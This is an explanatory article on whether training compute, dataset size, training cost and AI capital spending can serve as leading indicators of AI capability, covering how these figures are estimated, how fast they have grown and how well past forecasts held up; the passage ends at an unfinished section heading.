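# Training compute, data and spending as leading indicators of AI progress

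## What are compute, data and spending series, and why might they run ahead of AI progress?

A leading indicator is a quantity that people can see change before the outcome they want to predict. Building permits are a standard example in economics. Builders need a permit before starting a house, so a rise in permits this spring usually means more finished houses next year. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly track how much computation goes into AI systems, how much data the systems learn from, and how much money companies spend on them. Developers need all three to produce a model, so it is at least plausible that changes in these quantities help predict what the next models will do.

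### What goes into a model

A system such as ChatGPT is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction about a piece of data, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge and varied body of data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as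 the answer to a sum.

Running the finished model, called inference, is a separate expense that recurs with every question someone asks. This expense has grown with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would take an iPhone 12 more than 60,000 years. Because training compute is a total rather than a speed, a few chips running for a long time can reach the same figure as many chips running briefly. Analysts measure a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

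Dataset size is the number of examples a model learns from, such as images for a vision system, or words or fragments of words for a language model. Training cost is the cost of the computing and sometimes the staff. Bengio and colleagues estimate that acquiring the resources for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Capital expenditure (capex), the broadest of these measures, is what companies spend on lasting assets such as chips and data centres. Companies report it quarterly, whether the chips are used to train a famous model, run an experiment that fails or answer customers' questions.

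### The outcomes to be predicted

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress because models tend to reach the top of it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that compiles many of the input series. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is using results from systems tested on several of them, and a system scores higher if it does well on the hard ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Published scores can also shift slightly when new results are added.

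The time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a skilled human needs to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, defined it as the length of task, in human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually works several times faster than the person. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The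 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, and the strongest models of 2026 are nearing that limit.

Neither measure shows whether anyone uses the model. A forecaster needs data on users, revenue or adoption by industry to track use, and these move separately from both measures.

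### From money to use

Several steps separate a decision to spend from a model that people can use, and the case for inputs as leading indicators depends on how long those steps take. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the delay before the chips are ready grows with the size of the order.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Delay |
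|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The essay's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds around a year. This figure is rough, and near the end the essay discusses eight months as the expected figure and four as plausible.

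For the largest sites, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated November 2026, puts the time to build a one-gigawatt data centre at 2.1 years. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Epoch AI dates these projects from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures from when land clearing becomes visible to when the whole campus can draw a gigawatt. Between the two, it records the first sign of a live electrical load, which it places by default 150 days after the roof is finished.

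Individual projects vary widely around the average. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that projects in Epoch AI's data range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, and Quartz (2026) reports that the fastest, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, aimed at 12 months. Expected dates also change. The 2025 essay gave late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion campus, while the dashboard projects that it will hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different phases of the site, but anyone who used the 2025 estimate to date Meta's next jump in compute would now have to move that date about two years earlier.

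Once the chips are running, training takes weeks or months. Epoch AI judges runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish ahead. Post-training and safety tests follow. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023, though the gap varies by model.

The last step, from release to use, has no typical length. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* documents models and features that companies released late or not at all in those markets. It finds higher barriers for images, audio and live video than for text. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below 10%.

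Building a gigawatt campus on cleared ground, training a model for several months and refining it for half a year before release would take roughly three years if done one after another. In practice the steps overlap, because companies open large campuses one building at a time. A company can also train a bigger model without building anything, by moving chips from other work to the training run. Epoch AI's essay estimated that such transfers could keep training compute growing at its old pace for another year or two even if total computing capacity grew more slowly.

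When developers rented their chips, outsiders could observe almost nothing before a model came out. A data center campus that takes two years to build is visible in satellite images, so forecasters have had earlier warning as projects have grown. They can be less sure what the campus will run, because the owner has two years to change its plans.

### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

The idea that public bodies should watch these inputs predates the present building boom. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments were repeatedly surprised by technologies, such as facial recognition, that had been in research for over a decade. They wanted states to build a permanent capacity to measure AI, much as states measure inflation. Most of their proposal concerns testing deployed systems and tracking publications and benchmarks.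 They suggest tracking inputs as a supplement, because computing costs, data and funding may sometimes provide earlier "warning signs" of important progress than performance metrics or monitoring deployed systems.

Their main example was computer vision. Companies had gone from training on millions of images to training on billions, and the datasets had gone from distinguishing ten types of vehicle to hundreds. Whittlestone and Clark thought that studying such trends more closely could help show where vision systems were becoming more capable or more robust. In a footnote, they added the price of data as another kind of indicator. If useful datasets suddenly become much cheaper or easier to get, commercial use of the technology may be close. This is sensible, because firms that previously could not afford the data can then enter the market. Their argument about compute relied on the scaling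 laws then newly published, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute. They argued that a government that knew where large amounts of compute were in use would know early which companies were likely to produce powerful systems.

The paper offers these as illustrations and does not test them. It gives no dated case in which an observable rise in an input preceded the capability. Whittlestone and Clark do look back at the spread of commercial image and speaker recognition, but there they say benchmark results could have alerted governments, and those measure performance, not inputs. Their proposal gives good reasons to collect the series but does not establish how much anyone can infer from them.

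### Four tests of a leading indicator

To be useful for prediction, a series must move and become public before the outcome does, have a stable link to the outcome, and distinguish one possible outcome from another.

The case for inputs as leading indicators looks strongest on timing, since nobody can train a model on chips that do not exist. Over several generations of models, though, spending can also follow capability. The dashboard shows that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, in a surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI's essay predicts that investors will keep investing in steps, checking the returns before each new one. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors that "compute is revenues", Fortune (2026) reported. Huang has a commercial interest in saying so, but the remark does describe a loop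 in which spending is partly a response to earlier success as well as a cause of later success.

Even if a series runs ahead of AI progress, its data may be published too late to help a forecaster. Chip sales and capex are reported every quarter, and low-resolution satellite images of a building site are available about every three days. But outsiders often have to estimate a particular model's training compute after its release, when they can simply try the model. This delay is partly offset by delays in measuring outcomes. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, often publishes later than that, and skips some releases. Announced spending has the opposite problem of appearing too early. Sam Altman of OpenAI sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024 and was met with disbelief. A forecaster who had entered that sum in a series would have recorded a hope rather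 than actual spending.

A link between compute and capability can also break after holding for years. Bengio and colleagues observe that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. If so, a given amount of pretraining compute no longer implies the same capability as in 2023, and a formula fitted to older models will give misleading predictions until someone refits it.

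An indicator can help distinguish between possible outcomes only if it would look different depending on which one happened. This is easy to overlook because the series look so impressive on a chart. Compute, data, spending and benchmark scores have all risen for years, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate. But a model trained with ten times the compute of its predecessor could be better at law, at chemistry or at writing malicious software, and the compute figure would be the same in each case.

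### Three kinds of forecast

Forecasts built on these series make claims of three different kinds, and each needs its own evidence.

A forecaster may predict how capable the next models will be overall, for example that the best ECI score will pass a certain value by the end of next year. This kind of prediction is the closest to what the inputs measure, and it can be checked against the ECI or the time horizon. Another forecaster may predict which capability will appear next, for example that models will learn to find unknown flaws in software before they learn to run a laboratory experiment. A general score is of little use for checking this because, as Epoch AI cautions, a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own domain. The only fair check is the date when a model first showed the specific capability.

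The remaining claim is about the field or application in which progress will matter, such as medical diagnosis or warehouse work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential trends in other domains similar to the one in software, but at different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so a correct forecast for software would leave AI's ability at most other work unknown. Strong commercial interest in a field is also weak evidence that progress will come quickly. Amazon held a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items from shelves and stow them, then dropped it because, as Whittlestone and Clark understood it, progress had been slower than the company hoped.

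People tend to merge the three claims in public argument. Someone predicts from compute figures that models will improve, and when they do, people find a prediction about radiologists or lawyers more credible, even though the figures never supported it.

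## How are training compute, dataset size and training cost estimated?

Forecasts based on training compute, data and spending start from figures for individual models, but developers seldom publish all of these figures. When a developer doesn't state a model's training compute, analysts usually estimate it by one of two methods described in *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. The first is to count the operations that training requires, and the second is to calculate the total from the chips used and how long they ran.

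### Counting the operations

A model's size is its number of parameters, which are mostly its weights. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it multiplies every weight by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, a calculation of how much each weight contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

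training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³, although that figure probably comes from much the same arithmetic.

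For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, the formula should include only the parameters active for each token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the value in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that compares the compute of several open models. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

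Counting conventions also affect the series. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, counts high-precision and low-precision operations equally. Chips run faster at low precision, so a developer can raise its training compute by switching to it, without buying more hardware, though each operation is then less exact. Epoch AI also records compute for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model, separately from the main total. Its older *Epoch Database Guide* included fine-tuning in training compute.

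### Starting from the hardware

When nobody outside the company knows the number of parameters or tokens, analysts can use the chips:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large runs. For example, OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. At a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

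The peak speed used in this method is an assumption, because it depends on the number format, which developers do not always report. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report it, Epoch AI estimates that the choice of format could change the compute figure fourfold. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

Meta published enough about its first LLaMA models, from 2023, to apply both methods to the 65-billion-parameter model. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the operation count is 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP. The run used 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, and *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts the utilisation at 49.46%. Multiplying these figures gives 5.73 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 5% more. The short formula leaves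 out the steps in which the model compares tokens with one another, and this probably explains most of the gap.

This close match overstates the hardware method's accuracy, because the utilisation figure came from Meta's own report of how many tokens each chip processed per second. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates, and who used Epoch AI's utilisation range of 30–50%, would have estimated between 3.5 and 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is still a useful estimate. Amodei and Hernandez, who usually assumed 33% utilisation, aimed only to be within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, their two methods differed by about 7%. For Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 project, the hardware estimate was about 40% higher than the operation count.

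Estimating compute from the size of a cluster can give too high a figure, because a developer may use only some of the chips to train a model. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,000 H100 chips, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but the cluster held 24,000. Anyone who assumed that the whole cluster was used would have overestimated the training compute by at least 50%.

### What counts as data

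*Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), an Our World in Data chart built on Epoch AI's database, defines dataset size as the number of distinct examples, counting each once however often the model sees it. The unit differs by field, with timesteps for games, for example, so readers can compare one language model with another but not with an image model. In its older guide, Epoch AI told contributors to count words for language datasets. It now uses the smallest unit that triggers an update of the model, which for a language model is the token. The same text has more tokens than words, so a series that mixes the two will overstate growth in dataset size.

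GPT-3 shows why estimates of dataset size need to account for repeated data. Brown and colleagues assembled about 500 billion tokens but sampled the sources they considered better more heavily, relative to their size. Training went over Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only 44% of the filtered web pages from Common Crawl, by far the largest source. The model processed 300 billion tokens. Their table implies that roughly 240 billion were distinct, assuming that no text was repeated before the model had finished its source.

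Someone compiling these estimates carelessly could list GPT-3's data as 500, 300 or 240 billion tokens. The compute formula uses the 300 billion figure, because processing a repeated token takes as much compute as processing a new one. The 240 billion figure fits the definition of dataset size. The difference between these two quantities is much larger for models that go over their data many times.

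This definition counts distinct examples regardless of their origin, so it includes synthetic data, meaning examples that another model has generated. A developer who had a model rewrite every encyclopedia article in ten styles would multiply the tokens while adding hardly any new facts. Game-playing systems raised the same difficulty earlier, since a program that learns by playing against itself produces new timesteps for as long as it runs. In such cases the dataset grows because compute has grown, so a forecaster who treats the two as independent inputs counts the same spending twice.

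### What a training run costs

Developers keep the chips they buy after training ends, so counting the whole purchase towards one model would overstate that model's cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, instead estimated the amortised cost, which is the value the hardware lost during the training run plus the cost of electricity. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more computation per dollar, and Cottier and colleagues assumed a loss of about 28% a year, based on past rates of improvement. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,000 with its share of the server and network. At the assumed rate, that $30,000 of new hardware loses roughly $800 in value during a month of training.

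A simpler method is to multiply the hourly price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider by the hours used. Cottier and colleagues usually took the price for a three-year commitment, because large customers can negotiate well below the list price, but the rental figures were still about twice the amortised ones on average. Large developers mostly own their chips or have private agreements, so the rental price probably overstates what they pay. Both methods gave almost the same growth rate, so a forecaster who only wants the trend can use either, as long as they use the same one for the whole series.

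Neither includes the cost of staff or experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, to allow for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. For staff, they estimated how much of their time the contributors listed on each paper had spent on the model, typically about a fifth, and applied a median yearly pay of $330,000, including company shares.

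Staff costs made up 29–49% of the total for the four models, or 19–33% excluding equity. The percentage was highest for Gemini Ultra, whose report lists 941 contributors compared with 284 for GPT-4, but Cottier and colleagues suspect that their Gemini Ultra estimate is too high. Energy made up only 2–6% of the total.

GPT-4 shows how far apart the answers can be, depending on what the figure covers.

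| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware's loss of value plus energy, final run only | $40 million |
| Hardware's loss of value over the whole development | $90 million |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

All of these leave out the data centre building and the cost of acquiring training data.

The widely quoted figure of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. The ratios from Cottier and colleagues give a rough idea of how much experiments and salaries would add. If experiments bring the total compute to 2.2 times that of the final run, $6 million becomes about $13 million. If staff then make up 29–49% of the total cost, that total is $19–26 million.

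Those ratios come from four models by American companies and may not fit DeepSeek, so the result is only an illustration. Buying the chips would also have cost far more than using them for one run. The $6 million may still be a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat the run for someone who already had the recipe and could rent the chips. Comparing it with another company's entire budget is misleading.

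### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI gives each record in its database a confidence label. "Confident" means that Epoch AI is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction. For "likely" the factor is 10, and for "speculative" it is about 31. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year, so a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth and a factor of 10 about seventeen months.

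GPT-4's estimate is classed as speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. The usual figure is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of a factor of 31 either way would put the true value anywhere from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than the largest training run publicly known today. The GPT-4 estimate is probably more accurate than that, since the speculative category is broad, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it, even though it is one of the most important points on the chart.

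The cost estimates combine uncertain compute figures with uncertain prices. Cottier and colleagues put the true amortised cost at between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate for models trained on graphics chips, and between 0.2 and 5 times for models trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Google has never sold TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues used a price of about $5,000 per chip, a middle value between a likely manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia product.

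Only two models had known costs to compare with the estimates. The OPT-175B team had recorded 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million for that model, and the amortised method gave $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, the project's accounts implied a cost of about $1.2 million, which lies between the rental and amortised estimates.

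When someone fits a trend through dozens of models, random errors in the individual estimates largely cancel, but errors that all go in the same direction do not. Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models when it analysed what had driven the growth in compute, and utilisation among those models rose by about 10% a year. An analyst who assumes the same utilisation for every undisclosed run would miss that growth.

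### Which models are in the sample

Plots of training trends include only some models, and the choice of models affects the slope. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model counts as notable if it meets any of several criteria, including more than 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, a record result on a recognised benchmark, or a training cost above both $1 million and 1% of the most expensive model so far. Epoch AI's staff can also add models at their discretion. The older guide set the citation threshold at 1,000.

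A large training budget qualifies a model for the sample on the day of its release, but citations take years to accumulate. A cheap but influential model from last year may therefore be missing while an expensive one is already included, which would make recent growth in compute look faster than it was. Epoch AI also prefers to list the version of each model family that used the most compute, which suits a study of the largest runs but gives a poor picture of the typical model.

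Estimates of compute growth can depend heavily on how models are grouped. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months among models of ordinary size since 2010, and every 9.9 months among a separate group of very large models beginning in late 2015. Over two years, compute grows about 18-fold at the first rate and about 5-fold at the second. They first assigned models to the large group by intuition, then found a statistical rule that reproduced their choice, and they acknowledged that other interpretations were possible. Amodei and Hernandez, using 15 systems up to 2018, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, while another analyst who looked only at 2018 to 2020 found a doubling time of more than two years.

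Most studies now avoid this problem by tracking models that ranked among the highest in training compute when they were released. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top 10, although in April 2025 it used the top 5. The change matters little for the trend, since Epoch found similar growth with the top 5, 10 and 15. Cottier and colleagues found similar cost growth with the top 3, 5, 10 and 20. Growth was slower when they selected models by distance from the overall trend, because that rule excluded many of the cheaper early models. Growth was noticeably faster when they excluded models trained on TPUs, so uncertain TPU prices had affected the trend as well as the individual estimates.

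### When developers publish nothing

A top-10 list includes only models whose compute someone has estimated. If the year's largest training run is secret, a smaller one takes its place and the trend appears to flatten. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company had probably trained a larger model by then without publishing the compute used.

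When a model's training compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores are both known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the scores in question. These estimates are reasonable for a rough list of who has trained what, but they are useless for testing whether compute predicts capability, because they were derived from capability scores. Epoch AI marks these entries and warns researchers to exclude them from any such test. A forecaster who includes them will find a stronger relationship than the evidence supports. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* offers a partial safeguard by using different colours for figures reported by developers and figures estimated by Epoch AI.

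Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but concluded that the public record could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. He audited 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained models anyone can download, have a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have none, including every 2026 closed release in the sample.

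METR's time horizons have the opposite gap, because the 26 systems for which Costa found them are all closed. Only seven of the 62 systems therefore have both a compute estimate and a time horizon. Costa could draw a line through the seven, but he declined to treat it as a law because algorithms, data and inference effort had changed along with compute.

Costa, the sole author of this preprint, describes the 62 systems as an audit sample, not a census. He chose many of them because his intended analysis needed them, so the proportions do not describe AI models in general. But his point about the pattern of missing data does not depend on the exact proportions. Developers decide whether to disclose, and those that don't include makers of the strongest models. Treating the missing data as random would mean assuming that models with missing data resemble the others, which is doubtful for the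 models that forecasters most want to know about.

Epoch AI also estimates the total computing capacity each leading developer uses, in H100-equivalents with a 90% range. These estimates do not depend on developers disclosing figures for each model. But a company's total includes computing used for experiments and customers' requests as well as training, and it does not show how much went into any one model's final training run.

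## How fast have the series grown, and was that growth foreseen?

Analysts express growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time, and each converts to the other:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log(yearly factor)

A series that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months, and one that grows 2.5-fold doubles every nine months. Small differences in the growth rate become large over several years. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez found a 3.4-month doubling time and described it as roughly tenfold growth a year, but it works out to 11.5-fold. Over six years, a 3.4-month doubling time gives a 2.4-million-fold rise, while tenfold annual growth gives a million-fold rise.

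### The growth rates

The table covers models, hardware and spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers the leading machines in a dataset of more than 500, and Epoch AI tracks the record for the largest single data centre. The spending rates for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Epoch AI's research page *AI scaling*. Where a source gives only one form of the rate, the formula above gives the other.

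| What grew | Period | Sample | Per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1959–2012 | well-known results | 1.4× | about 2 years | Amodei and Hernandez |
| Training compute | 2012–2018 | 15 well-known systems | 11.5× | 3.4 months | Amodei and Hernandez |
| Training compute | 2010–2022 | models of ordinary size | 4.3× | 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute | 2015–2022 | very large models | 2.3× | 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
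| Training compute | 2010–May 2024 | notable models | 4.1× | 5.9 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute | 2018–May 2024 | top 10 at release | 4.2× | 5.8 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute | since 2020 | top 5 language models | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Training cost | rate given in November 2026 | frontier language models | 3.5× | 6.6 months | Epoch AI |
| Training tokens | 2020–2026 | GPT-3 and Trinity Large | about 2× | 12 months | Brown and colleagues; *UberWeb* |
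| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | large chip designers | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | over 500 systems | 2.5× | 9 months | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) |
| Largest data centre | since August 2024 | record holders | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023–2026 | one company | 4× | 6 months | Epoch AI |
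| OpenAI's compute spending | to late 2026 | one company | 3× | 7.6 months | Epoch AI |

The highest rate is based on only 15 systems, and the last of them, AlphaGo Zero, is unusual. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master were enough to distort the trend among the top 10 models, making growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards (3.3× a year instead of 4.2×).

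The growth rate for language models was also misleadingly high. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice as fast as that of AI models in general. Language models started small, and by about the time of GPT-3 in mid-2020 the largest had caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. After that, the compute of the top 10 language models grew about 5× a year, so a forecaster who extended the earlier rate would have overestimated later growth.

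A change in the trend also takes years to become visible. For models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. Those 27 months of data could not rule out either a near-stall or a return to the pace of 2018.

The rate for training tokens comes from only two models, GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) and Trinity Large (17 trillion), so a different pair would give a different rate. It is lower than the rate for compute, as expected when developers enlarge models as well as datasets.

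Chip sales have grown half as fast as the compute of the largest training runs. The two can grow at different rates for some time, because a developer can put a larger share of the world's chips into one run or keep them running longer, but neither the share nor the length of runs can keep increasing indefinitely.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip, so their growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a large run has grown 1.69× a year, the length of the run 1.53× and the peak speed of a chip 1.41×. At those rates, after six years a large run would use about 23 times as many chips, last 13 times as long and have chips eight times as fast.

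Epoch AI calculates each factor's share of the growth by dividing the logarithm of its growth rate by the sum of the three logarithms. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. If the sample includes only the top five models at any time, the share from more chips rises to 48%. The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measures directly, probably because some models are missing at least one of the three figures. Among models with complete records, the product of the three factors grew 4.3× a year.

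Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5× a year and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2× a year, close to the measured growth in compute, although the figures cover different periods. By the same logarithmic method, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending, using a longer series. Forecasting training compute therefore depends largely on forecasting how much companies will spend.

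Better chips also arrive unevenly. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Extrapolations from either period alone would have been badly wrong.

### Forecasts of training compute

In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth in training compute would last. They said that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit how efficient the chips could be. But they thought the growth could continue for several more years given enough economic incentive, and they warned against being confident that it would stop soon.

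Growth continued, but far more slowly. Over six years, doubling every 3.4 months implies a 2.4-million-fold increase. At 4.5× a year, the middle of Epoch AI's later range, the increase is about 8,300-fold. The expectation of rapid growth was right, but anyone who had planned for 2024 using the earlier rate would have overestimated the largest training run by a factor of nearly 300.

The faster pace could not last because the hardware would have cost too much, as a rough calculation shows. Amodei and Hernandez believed that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Suppose it cost $5 million and chip performance per dollar improved by 1.35× a year. After six years at the 2018 pace, the hardware for one run would have cost about $2 trillion, twice their figure for the world's yearly hardware budget. If runs had also lengthened by 1.53× a year, the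 hardware would still have cost about $150 billion. For comparison, the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost around $800 million.

In a 2022 paper also called *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that the 2012–2018 trend was unsustainable because of cost, hardware availability and the difficulty of engineering ever larger runs. They were right, but growth had slowed before the paper came out. Epoch AI dates the slowdown to about 2018, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

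Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that it worked. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to assemble. Cost may therefore not have been the main reason. Developers have since been willing to let costs rise 3.5× a year, so the cost argument was more useful for ruling out the old growth rate than for predicting the new one.

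Epoch AI checked its growth range of 4–5× a year against two past models. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, that rate would give 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and 4–8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data behind the range included both models. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI found that compute grew 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year for the top 10. Compounded to December 2023, those rates give about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Gemini Ultra's estimated compute falls within that range, but a forecaster in 2020 who did not know which rate to use would have had to allow for a fifteenfold difference.

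Later models offer a fairer test, because in 2024 Epoch AI had already recommended 4–5× a year as the baseline for future growth. Growth at that rate from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would reach 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within that range, but one model over 19 months is a short record.

Nobody outside the companies can extend the test to late 2026. The baseline implies that the largest run should have passed 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, but no developer has published a figure near that. Missing figures also make it hard to check Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which forecast ten notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the strongest closed models come without compute figures, so a low count could mean that the forecast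 was wrong or that companies had stopped publishing.

### A forecast of the world's chip stock

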